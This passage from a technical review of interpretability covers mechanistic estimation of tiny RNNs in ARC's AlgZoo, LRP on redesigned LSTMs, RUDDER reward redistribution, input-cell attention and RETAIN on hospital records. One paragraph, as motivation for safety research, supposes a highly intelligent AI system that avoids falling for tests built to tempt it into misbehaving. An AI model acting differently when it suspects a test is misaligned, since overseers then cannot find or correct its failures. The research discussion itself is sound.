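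The slides also suggest the Sokoban network as a test case for automating interpretability research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried something similar with the earlier study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-authored. They gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the study's results and web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 findings, while the best of the other AI research systems recovered about two. The 2025 study may have been in the models' training data, so the score may overstate what the agents discovered. The agents were better at finding information with probes than at changing the network's plans or explaining how it forms them. They also missed that the network builds paths from both ends.

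## Fully explaining networks of 10 to 432 parameters

Researchers have also been unable to fully explain a recurrent network with 432 parameters, about 3,000 times smaller than the Sokoban network. It is part of *AlgZoo*, a collection of RNNs and Transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, released the collection in January 2026. The center argues that researchers who hope to understand billion-parameter language models completely should first be able to explain networks of a few hundred parameters with ease.

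The family it has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the correct answer is the first position. These RNNs have no gates and no biases:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x_t + U h_{t-1}), \qquad y = V h_n$$

The hidden state starts at zero, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the network reads the last of the $n$ numbers, the output $y$ contains one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The test sequences consist of independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

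### Deducing accuracy from the weights

For the Alignment Research Center, explaining why such a network performs well means deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its weights, called a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that reads $n$ bits. Suppose a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only $100/2^n$, because nothing known about the structure links the tested inputs to the others. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same rule to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated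 on 100 samples, we can't assume from this that they are correlated in general. Winer concedes that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For a network that chooses among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis. The center therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One approach is to compare the squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks. With 10,000 random sequences, it typically estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network to within about 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

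The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to luck. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total is the surprise of the coincidences the explanation relies on plus whatever surprise remains about the result once we accept the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate is true three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the explanation and the remaining surprise now total about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half,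 so one of them is always true. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

The center calls a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. For example, picking one of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten bits. Both the total and the bits of optimization depend on which alternatives we regard as equally likely, so they are less exact than they look.

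### Ten parameters by hand

The smallest network in the family discussed here has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. The center's analysis led to ideal weights for this task:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When the inputs are 2 and then 1, the first input gives (2, −2), which ReLU turns into the hidden state (2, 0). At the second step, the recurrent weights turn this state into (−2, 2), and the new input adds (1, −1). The sum is (−1, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1). The output scores are −1 and 1, so the network correctly picks the second position. With the inputs reversed, the hidden state is (1, 0) after both steps, the scores are 1 and −1, and the network picks the first position. For any two inputs, the second score minus the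 first is $2(x_1 - x_2)$, so these weights never give a wrong answer.

The trained network has the same arrangement of signs but slightly different sizes. Rescaling its hidden units, which does not affect the output, makes its input weights exactly 1 and −1 as well. The difference between its scores is then

$$\Delta = a_1 x_1 - a_2 x_2$$

with positive coefficients that depend on which hidden units are active. If we plot all input pairs in a plane, there are six wedges around the origin, each with its own pair of coefficients.

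In four of the wedges, only one hidden unit is active at the second step, and the answer is always correct. For example, when $x_1$ is positive and only the second unit is active, $\Delta$ is proportional to $r x_1 - x_2$, where the recurrent weight $r$ is at least 1. In this wedge, $x_2$ is always less than $x_1$, so $\Delta$ is correctly positive.

Errors can occur only in the other two wedges, which surround the line $x_1 = x_2$ on either side of the origin. Both units are active there, and the answer is right for every pair only if $a_1 = a_2$. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$). If $a_1$ is larger by that amount, the network changes its answer at $x_2 = 1.0005\,x_1$ instead of $x_2 = x_1$, so it gets the inputs 1 and 1.0002 wrong.

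The error rate follows from the angle between these two lines. Their slopes differ by 1/2,048, which near a slope of 1 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 radian. The gap appears on both sides of the origin, so wrong answers occupy 1/2,048 radian of a full circle. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

$$\frac{1/2^{11}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

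This is very close to the rate Alignment Research Center researchers measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones adds 14 bits, comparing the two coefficients in the four error-free wedges adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. The 4 bits look redundant, since the sizes of the recurrent weights already settle those comparisons. The center considers the network fully understood because training probably had to use about that many bits of optimization to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is plausible, but nobody measured the bits of optimization.

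### From 32 to 432 parameters

Checking each region separately stops working for longer sequences because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, the center used approximate symmetries in the weights to do fewer separate calculations. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and the center thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network. In each case, the analysis led to a more accurate network with weights set by hand.

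| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers read | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units | No |

In the largest of the three, the researchers looked for hidden units with a recognizable function. They found that units 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum. Apart from small deviations in the weights, their updates are

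$$u_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u_2 - u_4)$$

The sum $u_2 + u_4$ is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. Unit 2 holds the old maximum, and unit 4 records how far the new number exceeds it. Units 6, 7 and 1 use these two values. The table shows the idealized values for the inputs 2, 5 and 1.

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
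|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

After the last step, adding the latest input (1) to units 6, 7 and 1 gives 2, 5 and 5, respectively. Unit 7 then represents the maximum of all the numbers, unit 6 the maximum without the second-to-last number, and unit 1 the maximum without the third-to-last. Leaving out the second-to-last number lowers the maximum from 5 to 2, so that number is the largest and the second-largest is 2. For each of the ten positions, the hand-built network with 99% accuracy computes the maximum of the numbers in the other positions.

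This still does not explain the trained network, because it covers only 5 of the 16 hidden units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, which makes them harder to separate into small groups. The researchers could not match most of the trained units to the 22 hidden units in the hand-built network. The analysis also leaves out the small deviations in the weights, which matter more for units further along the chain. As a result, nobody can derive the 95.3% figure from the running maxima.

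### Replies and later attempts

The center challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling using the same amount of compute. Since one estimate could be close by luck, it suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered networks.

Two people worked on the problem in the *AlgZoo* discussion on the forum LessWrong. The first examined what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state. A weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far reproduced these values with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be perfect) when the weights could vary with the time since the maximum. On some subsets of the data, the fit was only about 0.95. The commenter noted that the reply only partly explained how the network's weights produce this behaviour and did not cover how the network tracks the second-largest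 number's position.

In a series of replies, Keane reported that removing almost any single unit sharply reduced accuracy, so the network seems to use all of them. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and the output weights convert its angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift distinguishes sequences where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does.

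Another participant asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, every step is linear, so multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix for all the steps after the second of the two numbers. This is closer to a mechanistic argument, but it needs a separate matrix for each pair of positions and did not yield an accuracy estimate.

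Keane's simplification also removes the errors that an estimate would have to predict. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its mistakes on ordinary sequences must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which the formula for the final state omits.

The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports estimates that beat sampling for wide feed-forward networks, which have no recurrence. Hilton compares work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and accounting for the changes made by training to the much harder inductive step. The center also expects random RNNs to be much harder than random feed-forward networks, because RNNs reuse the same weights at every step and more structure can arise by chance.

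In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opened a contest for random feed-forward networks and described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". Contestants may use any method, so a good score does not require explaining the network. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports an adjusted error score 4.2 times lower than the sampling reference. The entry uses the same fixed set of evenly arranged inputs for every network, so its advantage comes from choosing test inputs well.

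### Whether explanations need to be this strict

The Alignment Research Center wants mechanistic estimates mainly for failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of $10^{-18}$, and estimating it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew from the system's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. The center adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving. A partial explanation gives little assurance in such cases, because the failure may come from the unexplained part or, as Winer stresses, from the way individually harmless parts interact.

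The standard is still looser than formal proof, which has to allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of a network. The Alignment Research Center considers such proofs unrealistic for large networks. For its mechanistic estimates, it assumes that parts do not interact in special ways until someone points out that they do, so an estimate can be wrong if the search for structure was not thorough enough.

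An accuracy estimate doesn't help with many practical questions. An engineer who asks why the forecast for one engine is so low learns nothing useful from the network's average error, however it was derived. The explanation behind the estimate may not help either. The Alignment Research Center expects that explanations of large networks may be as long and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm rather than a person would read them. Explanations can also be useful when they are far from complete. The partial explanation of the Sokoban network was enough to show how to repair its planning on larger puzzles.

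Cammarata is far more optimistic about large networks, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The two views are compatible because understanding a neuron requires much less than predicting a network's accuracy. In the 432-parameter network, for example, the functions of units 2 and 4 are about as clear as a neuron's function can be, but the 4.7% error rate remains unexplained.

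## An LSTM rebuilt for tracing delayed rewards

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues also changed the LSTM itself to make LRP easier to apply, whereas the methods described so far mostly left the trained network unchanged. Their test case was a simple game in which an agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag count, and the agent receives its reward at the end of the game.

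The final reward alone doesn't show which moves earned it. Arras and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the complete sequence of events and moves, and used LRP to divide the prediction among the steps. An agent could then learn from these shares as if they were immediate rewards.

### Changes to the memory cell

The modified cell follows these equations, where $a$ is 2, 3 or 4 and $a'$ is 1, 2 or 4:

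$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot a' \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The forget gate is fixed at 1, which effectively removes it. The cell therefore keeps everything it has taken in, and relevance does not fade with distance. In a standard LSTM, relevance shrinks with the product of all later forget gates.

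The cell input uses a sigmoid instead of tanh, so it is always positive. This prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling in the cell state, because such cancellation would make the epsilon rule unstable. But the cell state can then only grow, even during steps that contain nothing of interest. To limit this drift, the cell input and the input gate have negative biases. With $a = 2$ and a fully open input gate, 100 empty steps would add 100 to the cell state if the cell input's bias were 0, but only about 1.3 if it were −5.

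In the redesigned LSTM, the cell input receives only the external input, and the gates receive only the outputs of memory cells. Any relevance that reaches the cell input therefore goes directly to the current external input, whereas in a standard LSTM some of it would pass to earlier steps through the hidden state.

If a cell starts at zero and takes in 1.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the signal-take-all rule assigns those values 60%, 5% and 35% of the cell's relevance, no matter how many steps separate them.

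### Three versions, down to no gates

Arras and colleagues describe two further simplifications of this cell.

| Version | Gates | Effect on stored content |
|---|---|---|
| Nondecreasing cell | Input and output | Later inputs can hide or reveal it |
| Markov cell | Input | Later inputs cannot erase or hide it |
| Cell without gates | None | Every input adds to it directly |

An output gate can stay closed when an input arrives and open many steps later, so the input's contribution can depend on later events. Removing the gate prevents this, and Arras and colleagues describe the removal as preserving the Markov property.

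The last version only adds up the cell inputs, so there are no products for LRP to handle. They argue that it can still solve sequential problems because different cells can specialize on different time steps. However, the sum doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so this can only work if the inputs themselves indicate the time. Otherwise, the network could not learn the subtraction task, where order matters.

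The other versions are also limited, because a cell that never decreases cannot do what one of Karpathy's cells did and switch off at a closing quotation mark. A network could instead use one cell to count opening marks and another to count closing ones. This fits with Arras and colleagues' expectation that the simplified LSTM may need more memory cells. They leave the study of its abilities to future work and do not compare its accuracy with a standard LSTM's.

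### The moneybag and the input gate

For the game, Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM with Markov cells. Four binary inputs at each step indicated the moneybag, a coin and the two possible moves. The network stored the moneybag signal in memory and used it to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins.

Suppose the counting cell's gate has a bias of −4 and receives another 8 once the moneybag is in memory. The gate's value then rises from σ(−4) = 0.018 to σ(4) = 0.982. If each coin has a cell input of 1, three coins add 2.95 to the count with the moneybag and 0.05 without it. The signal-take-all rule assigns each coin a relevance of 0.98 and the gate none, so the moneybag receives no relevance, although the count would have been almost zero without it. The half rule assigns 0.49 to each coin and 1.47 to the gate, from which relevance can pass back to the moneybag.

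In the trained network, LRP also detected only the coins with the signal-take-all rule, but the proportional or half rule let it detect the moneybag and the moves leading to it as well. A small amount of relevance became trapped inside the LSTM, particularly at the input gate of the first step, which has no earlier cell outputs to pass its relevance to.

Dividing the credit equally between the moneybag and the coins is reasonable in this game because neither is worth anything without the other. The Shapley values would be 1.5 for the moneybag and 0.5 for each of the three coins.

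### Why the ranking of the rules changed

On standard LSTMs, signal-take-all clearly outperformed the half and proportional rules in both the deletion test and the arithmetic tasks. The redesign removed the main causes of those two rules' failures. The half rule lost half of the relevance to the forget gate at every step, but the new cell has no forget gate, so the rule applies only where content enters the cell. The proportional rule became unstable when a negative signal nearly cancelled the gate, but in the new cell the signal and the gate are both positive.

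The redesign also made signal-take-all worse. In a standard LSTM, an early input can affect a later cell input through the hidden state and receive relevance that way, even if the gates get none. The new cell has no such connection, so an input that acts only by opening another cell's gate cannot receive relevance under this rule.

The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all no longer applies either, because it relied on the signal's tanh being zero at zero, and a sigmoid is never zero. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) instead expands a product of two positive numbers, $x_1 x_2$, around the point $(r, r)$. The first-order terms are $r(x_1 - r)$ and $r(x_2 - r)$. As $r$ approaches zero, their ratio approaches $x_1 : x_2$, which is the proportional rule. Both terms also shrink to zero, so the expansion supports the ratio but not the amount of relevance.

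The evidence from the game is limited. Arras and colleagues show one sequence in which the moneybag is collected and another in which coins without the moneybag correctly receive no relevance. They don't report how often each rule succeeds over many games, and they didn't train an agent on the redistributed rewards.

### How RUDDER redistributes rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues had already used an LSTM to redistribute rewards for learning, in a method called RUDDER. It addresses weaknesses in two standard ways to learn from delayed rewards. Monte Carlo methods average the final rewards of many complete episodes, but those rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to the action being judged. Temporal difference methods update the estimate for each step from the estimate for the next one, so information about a late reward reaches early actions slowly.

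RUDDER can use LRP or Integrated Gradients to divide the reward, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred a simpler method. The LSTM predicts the total reward of the episode at every step, and each step receives the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = \hat{g}_t - \hat{g}_{t-1}$$

Suppose the predictions over five steps of the coin game are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 3, and the agent picks up the moneybag at the third step. The redistributed rewards are the changes in prediction, which are 0.5, 0, 2, 0 and 0.5. The moneybag receives 2 as soon as the agent picks it up, because the network now predicts that the coins will count. This method needs no rule for gates. The differences also depend only on what has happened so far, while LRP and Integrated Gradients use later events to score earlier ones, which can make the rewards vary more.

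The differences add up to the last prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any gap between that prediction and the actual reward. This leaves each episode's total reward unchanged, which let Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best strategy also stays the same, even if the LSTM divides the reward badly. In the ideal case, each step receives exactly the change in expected total reward. Expected future reward is then zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it.

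An LSTM can predict well without identifying the important step. If an agent needs a key, every state after the agent finds it may show that the agent has it, so the network can ignore the step where the agent found it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. They feed the network the differences between consecutive states, in which the key appears only when the agent finds it.

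The LSTM they used for Atari games resembles the Markov cell. It has no forget or output gate, its input gate receives only the outputs of memory cells, and its cell input receives nothing from them. It differs from the Markov cell in that its cell input uses tanh, so it can be negative. They used LRP in only one small task, with an LSTM of five nondecreasing cells.

### Learning speed and Atari scores

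In a task called The Choice, only the first of many actions matters, but random later events also affect the reward. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed over 100 runs. Q-learning is a temporal difference method.

| Method | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning | 66,141 | 383,422 |

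RUDDER's learning time hardly depended on the delay. In another task, where the first two moves determine a late reward, versions of RUDDER needed roughly 700 to 1,200 episodes whether the delay was 6 or 20 steps. The best competing method needed about 4,000 episodes at the shorter delay and about 36,000 at the longer one. The competing methods included reward shaping, which keeps the original delayed reward and adds extra rewards as hints. These hints came from the same kind of LSTM predictions that RUDDER uses, so RUDDER's advantage did not come merely from having a predictor.

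The results on 52 Atari games were less one-sided. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and trained each version with three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. Adding RUDDER raised the score from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest, two games with long reward delays. It lowered the score from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero.

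They traced most failures to the LSTM, including explaining away in Double Dunk and spurious rewards in Hero. A good explanation of the network does not prevent such failures. If the LSTM wrongly predicts a higher score after an irrelevant event, a faithful explanation will credit that event, and the agent will be rewarded for it. Faster learning is therefore evidence that the credit was useful in the game, but only indirect evidence that it described the network correctly.

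### Later assessments of RUDDER

Training the LSTM requires episodes with high rewards, which may be rare in difficult tasks. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaced the LSTM with a model built by aligning a few successful demonstrations to find the steps they share. The resulting agent mined a diamond in Minecraft, though not often.

Other researchers dropped the separate prediction of the total. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), some later methods directly fit rewards for each step so that their sum matches the total, and another spreads the total evenly over all steps.

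Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, compared RUDDER with a method that tests which parts of the state an action changes and credits only the decisions identified this way. In a simulated watch-repair business, the first decision determined the reward 50 steps later. Over 20 random seeds, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task and the new method 1,532. Selvakumar attributes RUDDER's weakness to its dependence on how well the LSTM has learned. The task suited the new method because the state had only a few components, all fully visible. Testing what each action changes was not practical for language-model agents, so Selvakumar instead used a fixed rule about which actions to credit.

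Reward redistribution is now used beyond LSTMs. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, apply it to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They split the reasoning into segments and use the language model itself to estimate how much each segment raised the probability of a reference answer and solution. They distinguish this credit assignment, which traces what led to the reward, from attribution, which traces what led to the sequence of steps. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) similarly redistributes the reward for a whole conversation among its turns.

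### Vanishing saliency

Fixing the forget gate at 1 is one way to keep early inputs from losing relevance. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) keeps the forget gate and instead gives early inputs a more direct route to the output. It studies saliency, the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to each input.

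When the influence of the recurrent weights has died out, their derivation leaves this factor for each step back in time:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

Multiplying such factors over many steps makes the saliency of early inputs vanish, but the derivation exaggerates this effect. Only the forget gates multiply at every step along the direct path through the cell state. The output gate and the final tanh apply once, at the end.

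### Input-cell attention

A standard LSTM receives only the current input at each step. With input-cell attention, it receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far. If the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs from step 1 to step $t$, the network computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ contains one attention weight per time step. A softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to 1, so each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of the inputs. $M_t$ replaces $x_t$ in the LSTM equations, either in full or, as in the experiments, after averaging its rows into a single vector.

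At the last step, the LSTM therefore receives the first input directly, scaled by its attention weight, so the derivative no longer has to pass through every intermediate state. The network also depends less on its recurrent memory, because its last step can access the whole sequence directly. When Ismail and colleagues used the mechanism only in the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in a standard LSTM but still vanished eventually.

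### Boxes hidden in noise

Ismail and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial series with 100 time steps and 100 features. Each series was random noise, except for a box of cells where they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The table shows how closely the saliency map overlapped with the input, with the network's accuracy in brackets. The self-attention version applies attention to the hidden states rather than the inputs.

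| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box | Varying position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) | 0.000 (49.1%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.000 (51.5%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) | 0.060 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) | 0.104 (77.6%) |

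Input-cell attention has the highest overlap in every column, but the comparison with the standard LSTM is less informative for the early box, where the LSTM's accuracy was close to chance. The LSTM had not learned to use that box, so a faithful map should not highlight it. The middle box is better evidence, because the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time and its map still missed the box.

The overlap scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because they compare the map with the absolute values of the whole input, including the noise. Even a map that marked exactly the box would score below 1. A second measure gives the distance between the map and the true box, scaled so that an empty map scores exactly 1. For the middle box, the LSTM scored 1.003 and input-cell attention scored 0.891, so the new maps are better than empty ones but far from precise.

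### Brain scans with a rest period

The more convincing test used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The networks used the activity of 360 brain regions to predict whether a person was playing a gambling game or doing a memory task. Each series contained 38 time steps of the task followed by 10 of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so a useful map should highlight the task period.

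More than 70% of the inputs ranked in the top 10% by the standard LSTM's map came from the rest period. Removing that top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. For the network with input-cell attention, removing its own top 10% lowered accuracy by 9.5%. These figures come from different networks, which may differ in how sensitive they are to the removal of any inputs.

Ismail and colleagues also removed from the standard LSTM's data the inputs that the input-cell attention map had chosen. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%, three times as much as when they removed the inputs chosen by its own saliency map. The LSTM therefore used information that its own map had missed, which supports the claim that the map was at fault, at least for plain saliency. Ismail and colleagues chose saliency to represent more complex gradient-based methods, but a derivative measures how sensitive the output is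 to a small change in an input, not how much that input contributed. The experiment does not show whether LRP would have missed the same inputs.

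## RETAIN on hospital records and the dispute over attention weights

Input-cell attention gives an LSTM more direct access to early inputs, but those inputs still have to pass through the LSTM to reach the output. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) avoids this in a model for hospital records. Two recurrent networks only compute weights, and the model makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the inputs. Doctors should then be able to see how much each diagnosis at each visit added to a patient's risk.

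The data came from Sutter Health, a large health system, and covered 14.4 million visits by 263,683 patients. Each visit had codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures, which Choi and colleagues sorted into 615 groups. Patients averaged 54 visits, with about three codes per visit.

### Five steps from visits to a risk

A visit $x_j$ enters the model as a vector of 615 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every code group that occurs in it. RETAIN turns a sequence of $T$ visits into a risk in five steps:

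1. A linear embedding turns each visit into a shorter vector, $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. The heart failure model uses vectors of 128 numbers.
2. A recurrent network reads these vectors from the last visit to the first. A linear layer turns its state at each visit into a score $e_j$, and a softmax over all the scores gives the visit weights $\alpha_j$.
3. A second recurrent network, also running backward, produces the variable weights $\beta_j$. This vector holds one value between −1 and 1 for each number in $v_j$.
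4. A weighted sum combines the visits: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$.
5. A linear output layer computes a score, $s = w^\top c + b$, and the logistic sigmoid turns the score into a probability.

RETAIN applies its attention weights to $v_j$, which depends only on visit $j$. Attention weights usually apply to the hidden states of a recurrent network, each of which already mixes information from several visits.

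Choi and colleagues compare the backward reading to a doctor who starts with the latest events and works back through the record. Reading backward also lets later visits affect the first visit's score $e_1$ and its $\beta_1$, which would be the same whatever happened afterwards if the network read forward. Each $\beta_j$ therefore depends on visit $j$ and all later visits, and each $\alpha_j$ depends on every visit because the softmax normalizes across all the scores.

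### The contribution of a single code

The embedding of a visit is the sum of the embeddings of its codes. If $E_k$ is the column of $W_{emb}$ that belongs to code $k$, then $v_j = \sum_k x_{jk} E_k$. Putting this into steps 4 and 5 gives

$$s = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} \underbrace{\alpha_j\; w^\top(\beta_j \odot E_k)\; x_{jk}}_{\omega_{jk}} \;+\; b$$

The term $\omega_{jk}$ is the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$. The contributions add up exactly to the score minus the bias $b$. The score is in log-odds, so the contributions do not add up in percentage points of risk.

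Suppose a patient has a skin disorder at the first visit, and an irregular heartbeat and heart valve disease at the second. Each embedding has two numbers, the output weights are $w = (2, 1)$, and the bias is −3. The recurrent networks produce the visit weights 0.2 and 0.8 and the variable weights $\beta_1 = (0.5, 0.2)$ and $\beta_2 = (0.5, 0.8)$.

| Code | Visit | Embedding | $w^\top(\beta_j \odot E_k)$ | Contribution |
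|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | 1 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 2 | (1.2, 1.0) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.60 |
| Valve disease | 2 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 |

The contributions sum to 2.5, so the score is −0.5 and the risk is 38%.

### Predicting heart failure

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 similar patients who did not. The models received the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis, or before the matching date for patients without one. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with heart failure a higher risk than a random patient without it.

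| Model | Uses the order of visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | No | 0.7900 |
| Network with one hidden layer on code counts | No | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network, two layers | Yes | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network with attention over its states | Yes | 0.8624 |
| The same, with visit weights from a backward network | Yes | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | Yes | 0.8705 |

The standard deviations are around 0.01, so RETAIN was not measurably less accurate than an ordinary recurrent network. It beat logistic regression by a large margin, but a simple network that receives only code counts achieved nearly half of that gain. The rest may come from the order and timing of the visits.

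The evidence on interpretation comes from one test patient, who had skin problems for some time, then heart problems, including an irregular heartbeat, and then a diagnosis of heart failure. RETAIN gave the skin codes very small contributions and the recent heart codes large ones. It predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure, about twice the share of heart failure patients in the data. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the risk fell to 9.0%. When they instead added two kinds of medication for the irregular heartbeat to the record, the risk fell to 21.7%, and the medications contributed negatively.

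The RETAIN paper takes the last result to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. The model learned only which codes tend to precede heart failure, so it cannot show what would happen if the patient took the drugs. The contributions match what a doctor would expect, which makes them plausible, but a match in one patient is weak evidence that they are faithful to the model.

### When a code disappears

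RETAIN is more transparent than an ordinary recurrent network because everything after the weights is a sum. But the contribution formula treats the weights as given. Removing a code changes $v_j$, both recurrent networks then read a different sequence, and all the weights may change. In the example above, this could happen in the following ways:

| Record | $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ | $\beta_2$ | Sum of contributions | Actual fall | Stated contribution |
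|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.2, 0.8 | (0.5, 0.8) | 2.50 | – | – |
| Without valve disease | 0.4, 0.6 | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Without irregular heartbeat | 0.2, 0.8 | (0.9, 0.84) | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

Removing valve disease shifts attention weight from the second visit to the first. This also reduces the contribution of the irregular heartbeat, so the score falls by more than the stated 0.80. In the last row, the network treats the two heart codes as partly redundant, so removing the irregular heartbeat increases the contribution of valve disease, which offsets some of the loss.

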